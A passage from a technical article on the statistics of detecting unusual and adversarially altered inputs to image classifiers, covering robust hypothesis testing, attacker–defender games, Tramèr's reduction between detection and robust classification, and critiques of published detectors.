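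When normal and unusual scores overlap, the effect is less extreme than in the example. In Araz and Spannowsky's simulation, 5% contamination cut a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 0.9%. They warn that the rate can instead exceed its target if unusual inputs also get into the data used to train the score.

Bashari and colleagues measured the loss with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and six other image collections as sources of unusual inputs. They compared three ways to treat the contaminated sample:

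- leave it as it is;
- remove the highest-scoring inputs, as many as there are unusual ones;
- have a person label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and remove only the ones that are truly unusual, a method they call Label-Trim.

The table gives average false-alarm rates when the target is 1%. The last two columns give the detection rate relative to the uncleaned sample's.

| Unusual share of sample | False alarms, uncleaned | False alarms, highest scores removed | False alarms, Label-Trim | Relative detection, Label-Trim | Relative detection, perfectly clean sample |
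|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 | 1.96 |

At 5% contamination, a perfectly clean sample would have nearly doubled the detection rate. Removing the highest scores caused too many false alarms because it also removed normal inputs, so new normal inputs with similar scores looked more extreme than they were. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this kind of error by the share of the sample removed plus the share that is unusual. If each is 2%, the false-alarm rate of a 5% test is at most 9%.

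Label-Trim avoids the problem by keeping normal inputs however high they score. Bashari and colleagues also tried using the 50 labels on randomly chosen inputs and calibrating only on the normal ones. With at most 50 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/51, or about 2%, so the detector never flagged anything at a 1% target.

### Huber's robust test

Conformal calibration controls only false alarms. Peter Huber introduced a test in 1965 that limits both error rates when the defender knows P0 and P1 approximately. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) summarises the theory.

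Huber replaces each distribution with a set of distributions near it. In one version, the set for P0 contains every mixture (1 − ε)P0 + εH, where H can be any distribution, and the set for P1 is defined the same way. Up to a fraction ε of inputs can therefore come from any source, such as a faulty sensor. In another version, each set contains every distribution within total variation distance ε of the original.

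The defender wants the test with the smallest worst-case error over the two neighbourhoods. Huber proved that each neighbourhood contains one member of a least favourable pair, the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart. The best test for this pair also has the smallest worst-case error over the neighbourhoods. It clips the original likelihood ratio L, replacing values above an upper limit with that limit and values below a lower limit with the lower limit.

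For the bell curves N(0,1) and N(2,1) with ε = 5%, the limits are about 0.15 and 6.65, so inputs above 1.95 count as 1.95 and inputs below 0.05 count as 0.05. The worst-case error sum for a single input rises from 0.317 to 0.401, because the contamination can put 5% of each distribution on the wrong side of the threshold. Clipping doesn't affect the threshold at L = 1, so the robust and ordinary tests are the same for single inputs.

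Clipping matters for batches, where the test adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Without clipping, an input at 0 contributes −2 to the sum and a faulty reading of 20 contributes +38, enough to cancel nineteen inputs at 0. With clipping, they contribute about −1.89 and +1.89, so the faulty reading cancels only one input at 0. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) notes that Huber's worst-case guarantee holds for any number of inputs.

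The defender still has to choose ε, and a test designed for slightly too little contamination can fail completely. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions with only three possible inputs for which such a test's error sum approaches 1 as the batch grows. More inputs don't help once contamination has moved the average of the clipped log-ratios across the threshold. Choosing ε slightly larger than necessary is safer, but for some distributions it greatly increases the number of inputs the test needs.

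In Huber's mixture model, contamination arrives at random. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) also considers an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which inputs to replace.

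## What if an attacker chooses inputs to pass the detector?

An attacker who knows the detector can choose inputs that it accepts, so P1 now depends on the detector and on how far the attacker may change each input. Le Cam's identity still applies to every distribution the attacker could produce within the permitted change, so the limit on detection is now the smallest total variation between P0 and any of these distributions.

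### Moving a bell curve

Suppose that normal inputs follow N(0,1), unusual ones start as N(2,1), and the attacker can move each unusual input by up to 1. Moving them all left by 1 turns N(2,1) into N(1,1). The total variation falls from 0.683 to 0.383, and the smallest error sum rises from 0.317 to 0.617.

Neither side can do better than this:

1. Whatever the detector, the attacker can move every unusual input by 1. The detector then has to distinguish N(0,1) from N(1,1), so its error sum is at least 0.617.
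2. The defender can put the threshold at 0.5, which flags 30.9% of normal inputs.
3. The attacker can't bring an input below 0.5 if it starts above 1.5. The detector therefore misses at most the unusual inputs that start below 1.5, which are 30.9% of them.
4. The error sum is then at most 0.617, whatever the attacker does.

Step 3 holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and looks at each input before moving it. A defender who keeps the old threshold of 1 misses half of the unusual inputs and has an error sum of 0.659.

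| Largest permitted change | Smallest total variation | Smallest error sum | Best detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 63.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.453 | 44.2% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 26.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 12.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5% |

At 2, the attacker can make the distributions identical, and detection is no better than chance.

Larger batches help as long as the attacker can move each input by less than 2. If the limit is 1, the average of a batch can't fall by more than 1 either, so the same proof works for averages. A batch of four then brings the total variation back to 0.683.

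Images contain thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. Suppose an input has 100 independent numbers, each following N(0,1) if the input is normal and N(0.2,1) if it is unusual. Together these small differences give the same total variation as before, 0.683, but an attacker who can change every number by 0.2 can reduce it to 0. If the whole difference were in one number, with a mean of 2 instead of 0, the same attacker could only reduce the total variation to 0.632.

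Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) study a similar problem in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, where the attacker shifts inputs from both distributions. The test with the smallest worst-case error ignores every number in the input where the attacker could cancel the difference between the distributions, and gives the other numbers less weight. This is too cautious when the attack is weak, so Puranik and colleagues propose a test that estimates the attack. For each distribution, this test finds the permitted change that would best explain the input, then chooses the distribution that leaves the smaller discrepancy. In simulations, it did nearly as well as the cautious test against the strongest attack and better against weaker ones.

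### Barni and Tondi's game

In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) analyse batches as a game between a defender and an attacker. They assume the inputs take finitely many values and are independent before the attack.

- The defender receives a batch of n inputs and decides whether it came from P0. The false-alarm rate must fall at least as fast as e^(−λn), for some chosen λ. The defender may use only the frequency of each value in the batch, and not the order of the inputs.
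- The attacker takes a batch from P1 and alters it before the defender sees it. The average change per input, called the distortion, can't exceed a limit L.
- The defender wants the lowest possible miss rate and the attacker wants the highest.

For large batches, the defender has one best rule, whatever the attacker does:

1. Under P0, a batch with frequencies F has a probability of about e^(−n·KL(F‖P0)).
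2. If KL(F‖P0) is below λ, flagging batches with these frequencies would break the limit on false alarms, so the defender has to accept them.
3. The number of possible sets of frequencies grows only as a power of n. The defender can therefore flag all other batches, and the false-alarm rate still falls about as fast as e^(−λn).

The rule doesn't depend on P1, so the defender doesn't need to know P1. The attacker's best reply is to bring the frequencies as close to P0 in KL divergence as the limit L allows. Since the defender's rule is best against every attack, this pair of strategies is the only rational outcome, or equilibrium.

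The attacker wins if the permitted changes can turn P1 into some distribution that the defender has to accept. Barni and Tondi call the set of all such P1 the indistinguishability region. The miss rate falls exponentially as the batch grows if P1 lies outside this region, but not if P1 lies inside it.

A smaller λ lets the defender accept fewer batches, which shrinks the region. As λ approaches zero, the defender accepts only frequencies very close to P0, so the attacker has to turn P1 into P0 itself. The earth mover's distance measures how much work this takes. If P1 is a pile of earth and P0 is the shape it should have, the distance is the least work needed to reshape the pile, where work is the amount of earth times the effort of moving each unit. If each input is a single number, one plan that takes the least work moves the smallest values in P1 to the smallest values in P0 and continues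 upwards in order.

Barni and Tondi define the security margin as the largest distortion at which the defender can still distinguish the two sources reliably. They prove that it equals the earth mover's distance between the sources. If the distortion is below the margin, the defender can make both error rates as small as they like by using a large enough batch, but no batch size is enough if the distortion is above it.

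For two normal distributions and squared changes, the margin is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For N(0,1) and N(2,1) this gives 4, which corresponds to moving every input by 2, as in the table. Barni and Tondi also analyse a limit on the largest change to any single input, which is the usual limit for images. The margin is then the largest change in the optimal plan, which is 2 in this example. If both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, an average squared change of 1 makes the distributions identical, but no cap on individual changes is high enough, because the plan moves inputs in the tails arbitrarily far.

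### The game with two coins

Suppose the normal source is a fair coin, the unusual source is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and distortion is the share of flips that the attacker changes. To make the biased coin look fair, the attacker must change at least 30% of all flips from heads to tails, so the security margin is 0.3.

If the attacker can change only 10% of the flips, an unusual batch passes only when it contains at most about 60% heads. The probability of this falls as e^(−n·D), where D is the KL divergence of a 60% coin from an 80% coin. The table uses this exponent for a rough estimate of the batch size.

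| Share of flips the attacker can change | Exponent of the miss rate, in nats | Flips for a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | about 21 |
| 10% | 0.105 | about 44 |
| 20% | 0.028 | about 163 |
| 30% | 0 | no number is enough |

Random noise does much less damage than an attacker. If noise reverses a random 30% of the flips, some tails also become heads, and the unusual coin still shows 62% heads, so a long enough batch will reveal the difference.

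An attacker might also watch the inputs as they arrive and adapt. *Hypothesis Testing for Adversarial Channels* (Modak, Sangwan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier theorem for this case. For each input, the attacker can first look at all the earlier ones, then picks a distribution from a fixed convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members). The best exponent for the miss rate is the smallest KL divergence of P0 from any distribution in the set, so adapting doesn't lower the exponent below what the attacker could get with one fixed distribution. For example, if the attacker can set the chance of heads anywhere between 70% and 80% before each flip, the exponent is 0.087, the same as if the chance were fixed at 70%.

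### When the defender has only training data

A defender usually knows P0 only from a sample. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013), the defender compares the batch with a training sample from P0, whose size grows in proportion to the batch size. The defender pools the two and measures how far the frequencies in each differ from those in the pool. The test must keep false alarms rare for every possible P0, so it accepts more batches than it would if P0 were known, and the indistinguishability region for a given λ is larger. The region is the same whether the attacker has the defender's training sample or a separate one.

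The 2014 analysis shows that the security margin nevertheless stays the same, because the region shrinks to the one for a known P0 as λ approaches zero. Training data affect only how fast the errors fall. In the coin example without an attack, the exponent is 0.223 if the defender knows P0, 0.105 if the training sample is as large as the batch, and 0.201 if it is ten times as large.

The margin does shrink if the attacker can corrupt the training data. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) assumes that the defender knows what share of the data is fake but not which inputs. Suppose an attacker adds 231 fake heads to 769 genuine flips of the fair coin. The sample then has about 616 heads and 384 tails. But 769 genuine flips of the 80% coin plus 231 fake tails would give about the same counts. The defender must keep false alarms rare in both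 cases, so they have to accept batches from the 80% coin even if the attacker leaves them unaltered.

In general, the attacker blinds the defender by supplying a share TV/(1 + TV) of the training data, or TV/2 if the attacker can choose genuine inputs to replace instead of adding new ones. For the two coins, these shares are 23% and 15%. Smaller shares still reduce the security margin. With 10% fake data, the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.19 if the attacker added the fakes and to 0.1 if the attacker replaced genuine inputs.

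### Tests that can abstain

An operator who suspects tampering may prefer to make no automatic decision. Managoli and colleagues study a test that either picks which of two distributions a batch came from or abstains. Picking the wrong distribution always counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only if nobody has corrupted the batch.

The best test picks a distribution when the frequencies in the batch are close enough to it in KL divergence, and abstains when they are close to neither. Suppose the normal coin lands heads 10% of the time and the unusual one 90%, and the probability of error on a clean batch of n flips must fall as e^(−0.1n). The test then picks the normal coin when at most 25.7% of flips are heads, the unusual coin when at least 74.3% are, and abstains in between.

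Managoli and colleagues consider three kinds of contamination. In all of them the attacker sees the whole batch before choosing the replacements:

- In memoryless ingress, each input is open to replacement with probability ε, independently of the others.
- In fixed-weight uniform ingress, exactly a share ε of the inputs is open to replacement, in random positions.
- In strong contamination, the attacker chooses which share ε to replace.

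Their formulas give the following exponents for the probability that the test mistakes a corrupted batch from the unusual coin for a normal one.

| Share of inputs, ε | Memoryless ingress | Fixed-weight uniform ingress | Strong contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.024 | 0.096 | 0.009 |

Strong contamination always gives a lower exponent than fixed-weight ingress, because the attacker can replace exactly the inputs that look most unusual. Memoryless ingress is also worse for the defender than fixed-weight ingress, because the attacker may by chance get access to a far larger share of inputs than expected. Whether memoryless ingress is worse than strong contamination depends on ε.

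With the option to abstain, the test has an exponent of 0.61 under strong contamination at 20%. A test that always chose between the coins, with a cut-off at 50% heads, would have an exponent of only 0.15. However, the abstaining test makes more errors on clean batches, where its exponent is 0.1, compared with 0.51 for the test that always chooses. Many of these errors are abstentions that a person could resolve.

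### Altering normal inputs without leaving a trace

Attacks on classifiers usually start from normal inputs, and the detector has to identify the altered ones. An attacker who sees the inputs first can make large changes without affecting their distribution. For example, replacing every draw x from N(0,1) with −x changes nearly every number but leaves the distribution exactly the same.

Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, asks how far this can go when the attacker can't choose the size of each change. The attacker sees n draws from N(0,1) and must either leave each one alone or move it up or down by exactly a. The result depends on the share of draws that the attacker may leave alone. Smirnov proves that there is a critical share, G(a):

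- If the attacker has to leave less than G(a) of the draws alone, by any fixed margin, some test detects the attack reliably when n is large.
- If the attacker may leave slightly more than G(a) alone, every test's error sum approaches 1.

For a = 1, G is about 0.9%, so the attacker can move about 99% of the draws by one standard deviation and the altered sample still looks like an untouched one. For a = 2, G is about 37%.

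The test that catches the attacker below the critical share is simple:

1. Divide the number line into intervals of width a, with one centred on zero, and colour them alternately black and white, starting with black at zero.
2. In a large untouched sample, the share of draws in black intervals exceeds the share in white ones by about G(a).
3. Moving a draw by a always changes its colour. If the attacker moved every draw, the difference would become −G(a).
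4. Each draw left alone can raise the difference by at most 2/n compared with moving it. If the attacker leaves a share s alone, the difference is at most −G(a) + 2s.
5. To restore the difference to G(a), the attacker needs s to be at least G(a).

Smirnov proves the other half by constructing an attack that, except for a small chance of failure, turns independent draws from N(0,1) into other independent draws from N(0,1). No test can distinguish the new draws from the old ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know the test.

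The attack requires seeing the sample first. If the attacker has to choose the changes in advance, the changes can't depend on the draws, and the average square of the numbers rises from 1 to 1 + a². For a = 1 the average square doubles, which is detectable even with a fairly small sample.

### What this means for classifiers

A successful attack has to change the network's answer as well as pass the detector. An attacker who leaves normal inputs unchanged gets a total variation of zero but causes no additional mistakes. To make the network call a dog a cat, the attacker has to alter the dog so that it passes as a normal cat.

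The two sources in Barni and Tondi's game then correspond to two classes, with P0 the distribution of normal cat images and P1 the distribution of dog images. The security margin is the earth mover's distance between them. If every dog image differs from every cat image by more than the permitted change, a detector that could identify exactly which images show cats could catch every altered dog image that the network classifies as a cat. Such a detector would need to learn most of what a robust classifier learns, so detecting altered images is closely related to classifying them robustly.

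The margin is too optimistic for an operator who can't tolerate one successful attack. It applies to an attacker who must disguise a whole batch, but an attacker who needs only one success can pick the dog that looks most like a cat. Nobody can calculate the margin for real photographs.

### Uncertainty scores under attack

A detector that uses only an uncertainty score makes the attacker's task easier. The network has to call the altered dog a cat and give it a score typical of normal images, but the dog doesn't have to look like a normal cat. By the data-processing inequality, the smallest total variation the attacker can achieve between the score distributions of normal and altered images is no larger than the smallest achievable between the distributions of the images themselves. It may be zero even when the images are easy to tell apart. In practice, attackers who take the uncertainty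 score into account have defeated detectors based on it.

The defender can try to limit how much an attacker can lower the score. If no permitted change can lower it by more than δ, the detection rate under attack is at least what it would be without an attack and with a threshold δ higher. For example, suppose the scores of normal and unusual inputs follow N(0,1) and N(2,1). If training reduced δ from 1 to 0.5, the guaranteed detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate would rise from 26% to 44%.

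Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked inputs with the correct labels, appears to make uncertainty scores harder to manipulate. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, studied attackers who lower the network's uncertainty to avoid inspection, or raise it until the system is too uncertain to use. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that this training also makes uncertainty estimates more resistant to common attacks, without a separate defence. But a score that is hard to manipulate may still be lower for unusual inputs than for normal ones.

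## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detectors can withstand attacks at most twice as large as classifiers can, even though a detector only has to notice that an image was altered and doesn't have to work out what it originally showed. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to ε can build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, and anyone with such a classifier can build such a detector.

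### Counting errors with and without rejection

Tramèr uses "detector" to mean the network and its detection method together, a single system that outputs either a class or a rejection. Let x be a normal input with correct class y, and let z be any altered version within distance ε of x.

- The risk is the share of normal inputs for which the system does not output y. A rejection counts as an error here, so the risk includes false alarms.
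- The robust risk of a classifier that can't reject is the share of normal inputs for which some z gets a class other than y.
- The robust risk with detection is the share of normal inputs for which the system fails on x itself, or accepts some z and gives it a class other than y.

Under the third definition, a system that rejects every input has a risk of 100%, but rejecting an altered input carries no penalty, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) refines the definition by adding a penalty for such rejections.

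### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has robust risk β at distance ε. The new classifier copies the detector's answer whenever the detector accepts the input. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's class. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see that this works, suppose an attacker moves a normal input x, on which the detector does not fail, to a point z at most ε/2 away.

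1. If the detector accepts z, it outputs y, because z is within ε of x.
2. If it rejects z, the search finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.
3. Any accepted input that the search finds is within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector must therefore give it class y.

The classifier is right wherever the detector is robust, so its robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. Its risk on unaltered inputs is also no higher than the detector's.

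Suppose every cat is at 0 on a line and every dog is at 10. A detector outputs "cat" up to 1 and "dog" from 9 upwards, and rejects everything in between, so moving an animal by up to 8 never makes it output the wrong label. A classifier can use this detector by searching within 4 of its input for a point the detector accepts, then outputting that point's label. If an attacker moves a cat to 4, the detector rejects it, but the classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds only points labelled "cat", and answers "cat". If the cat is moved to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and could find either label, but the classifier is only guaranteed to be correct for changes up to 4.

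Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". A receiver who rejects any string except these two detects up to two flipped bits. A receiver who picks the nearer codeword can correct one flipped bit, but reads 000 with two flipped bits as "yes".

### From a classifier to a detector

Suppose a classifier has robust risk β at distance ε/2. The new detector accepts an input z only if the classifier gives the same class to every input within ε/2 of z. Let x be a normal input on which the classifier is robust.

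1. The classifier gives class y to everything within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x and outputs y.
2. If an attacker moves x to z, at most ε away, the midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives the midpoint class y.
3. If the detector accepts z, then z has the same class as the midpoint, which is y. Otherwise the detector rejects z. It is robust on x in both cases.

In the line example, a classifier with its boundary at 5 withstands changes of up to 4, and the construction produces nearly the same detector as the original. But if one cat were at 2, the new detector would reject it even without an attack. The new detector's accuracy on normal inputs can fall as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

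Tramèr states the result for any metric, but this half of the proof needs a midpoint between the original and perturbed inputs. Suppose the only inputs are the bits 0, labeled "cat", and 1, labeled "dog". A classifier is trivially robust to half a flip, but no detector is robust to a whole flip. When pixel values are continuous, midpoints exist under both Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel.

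### Which limits carry over

If every classifier has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε, then every detector has a robust risk of at least β at distance 2ε, since a better detector would yield a better classifier. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports 2ε.)

For example, suppose two equally common classes of clean input follow N(0,1) and N(2,1). An attacker who can move each input by 0.5 can reduce the distance between the means from 2 to 1, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 30.9%. The table gives the lowest possible values.

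| Largest change | Robust risk without rejection | Robust risk with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

At a change of 1, the option to reject lowers the risk from 50% to 30.9%, so it helps considerably at a fixed distance. But it can't lower the risk below that of classification without rejection at half that distance.

The reduction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no new examples, so limits on learning robust classifiers from data also carry over to detectors. Tramèr applies the reduction to earlier results that robust classification needs more training data and that, for some tasks, raising accuracy under attack lowers ordinary accuracy.

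Computational limits on robust classification do not necessarily apply to detection. The classifier built from a detector has to search every input near z, which is intractable for a neural network, so an efficient detector yields only an inefficient classifier. Researchers have constructed distributions for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions, but an efficient detector could still exist for them.

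The proof also fails for adversarial patches, where the attacker may replace one small block of pixels. Two patches in opposite corners don't combine into one slightly larger patch, so the triangle inequality doesn't hold.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors, converting their error rates with the inequality

robust risk with detection ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + classification error on normal inputs.

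One CIFAR-10 detector had at most 20% false alarms and 19% misses, and its network misclassified 5% of normal images. Together, these rates imply that a classifier could be at least 56% accurate on images changed by a Euclidean distance of up to 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% accuracy at a distance of 2.

The table compares some of the claims with the best classifiers at half the distance, as of 2022. These limits apply to each pixel.

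| Images | Detector's limit | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That description fits most of the 12, but a few were better by only a few percentage points. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, while Tramèr read their results as claims about every attack within the limit. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

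One claim was clearly impossible because it allowed changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can make changes that large can often substitute a real image of another digit, much as in the game with a security margin.

Tramèr argues that the implied classifiers would be a breakthrough even though they are inefficient, because nobody knows how to use extra computation at test time to make classifiers more robust. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data instead. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images. This argument rests on current knowledge and is not a proof, so the audit identifies suspicious claims but doesn't refute them.

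The argument is weaker for certified defences, whose accuracy is proven, because unlimited computation could certify an existing classifier by checking every nearby input. Even so, the best certified results closely matched the factor of two, with 39% certified accuracy for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

### Comparing new claims with current classifiers

Tramèr's main illustration was a hypothetical detector with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Such a detector would imply the existence of a classifier with 90% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. The best classifier then known that was trained without extra images had about 79%. These figures are now out of date.

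*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under standardised attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the top model reaches 73.71% and the second 73.10%. The top model still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 models at this perturbation limit, none published after 2024.

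The 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 is the right comparison for a detector at 16/255. For a detector at 8/255, the right comparison is accuracy at 4/255, which RobustBench does not list for CIFAR-10. The leading model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 73.71% and the 93.68% it achieves on unaltered images. Tramèr's 79% comes from 2021 work whose largest models score 64% to 67% at 8/255, below the current 73.71%, so the best accuracy at 4/255 is probably now above 79%.

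Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading model on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% as models and training sets grow. People also score about 90% on images altered to fool this model, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their labels. A detector is allowed to reject those images, so the plateau does not limit detectors at 8/255. If the prediction holds for all classifiers, detectors can reach at most about 90% at 16/255.

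In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), adding a detector raised a classifier's accuracy under an adaptive attack from 55.88% to 83.08%, counting flagged attacks as correct. False alarms on normal images would lower this figure under Tramèr's definition. If the attack used the common perturbation limit of 8/255, a current classifier might reach 83% at half that limit, so Tramèr's reduction gives no strong reason to doubt the result. It doesn't confirm the result, though, because a stronger attack could still lower the accuracy.

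*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case guarantee based on the margin, the difference between the network's highest class output and the next highest. Suppose changing an input by a distance of at most ε can alter the difference between any two outputs by at most B. A successful attack moves the highest output from the correct class to another class. That output can exceed the correct class's output by at most B, so the margin after the attack is also at most B. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most B therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

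Detectors with this guarantee can raise many false alarms. At a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one detector flagged 93.6% of normal images with an ordinary network and 32.2% with an adversarially trained one. Because of these false alarms, even the second system's accuracy with detection is at most 67.8%. RobustBench lists a classifier with 84.97% robust accuracy at the same limit, so the claim easily passes Tramèr's test. For ordinary networks, B is too hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each input. On one such network, the detectors caught every attack tested, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them.

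### Why a high AUROC doesn't contradict the theorem

Robust risk counts a normal input as a failure if any permitted change to it defeats the system, whereas an AUROC measures detection on one fixed collection of altered inputs. Suppose ten attacks each get past a detector on a different 5% of images. The detector catches 95% of each attack's images, but an attacker who tries all ten attacks succeeds on half of the images. A new attack designed for this detector might succeed on every image.

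A detector with a high AUROC can also have a high miss rate at the threshold an operator chooses, as in the earlier example with blurry normal images. Tramèr left out detectors for which only an AUROC was reported, because AUROC gives no useful bound on robust risk.

### A provable detector from October 2026

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, claim the first guarantees for when detection must succeed. Their detector uses both the network's features for an image and a copy of the image with every pixel value rounded to a nearby prime number. A secret key determines whether each value is rounded up or down. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41.

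The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours under each description and compares the two groups using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It matches points in different spaces so that distances within each group agree as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. This mismatch should grow under attack, because an attack should move the features towards the wrong class while barely changing the rounded pixels.

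The proof gives an upper limit on the mismatch for normal images and a lower limit for altered ones. If the second exceeds the first, a threshold between them separates the two kinds. This depends on several assumptions:

- The average squared shift in the features is at most dσ²ε², where d is the number of pixel values and σ is a constant.
- An altered image keeps the same nearest neighbours as the original.
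- In feature space, some neighbours are much closer to the altered image than others, and this gap exceeds the spread of the neighbours in the rounded space.
- The attacker doesn't know the key.

Because of the first assumption, the guarantee covers average perturbations but not worst-case ones. Kaul and colleagues convert the average into a limit that holds with high probability, but an attacker can look for the exceptions. An upper limit on the shift also can't show that an attack must move the features far enough to be noticed. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the separation grows with ε², yet their explicit formula for the gap subtracts a term proportional to ε, so the guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack gets larger. The second assumption also conflicts with the method's premise that attacks move images into the neighbourhood of another class.

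The key may hide little from an attacker, who can predict the rounded image almost exactly without it. With four decimal places, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding moves a pixel by less than 0.0036, which is under one brightness step (1/255).

Against fixed attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99. For AutoAttack, the system handled 94.9% of images correctly, by classifying normal ones or blocking attacked ones. If half the test images were attacked, the failure rates on normal and attacked images add up to 10.2%. If this result held for every attack, it would imply a classifier with about 90% accuracy at half the attack's perturbation limit. That limit was 4/255 or 8/255, and the corresponding accuracies of the best classifiers in Tramèr's audit were 85% and 79%.

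The detection rate fell to between 84% and 90% under adaptive attacks on three image collections. Those attacks tried to change the predicted class while keeping both descriptions close to those of the original image, but they did not target the detector's output. An attacker only needs to find an altered image whose two descriptions agree as well as a normal image's do, even if they differ from the original's. A more direct attack might therefore lower the detection rate further.
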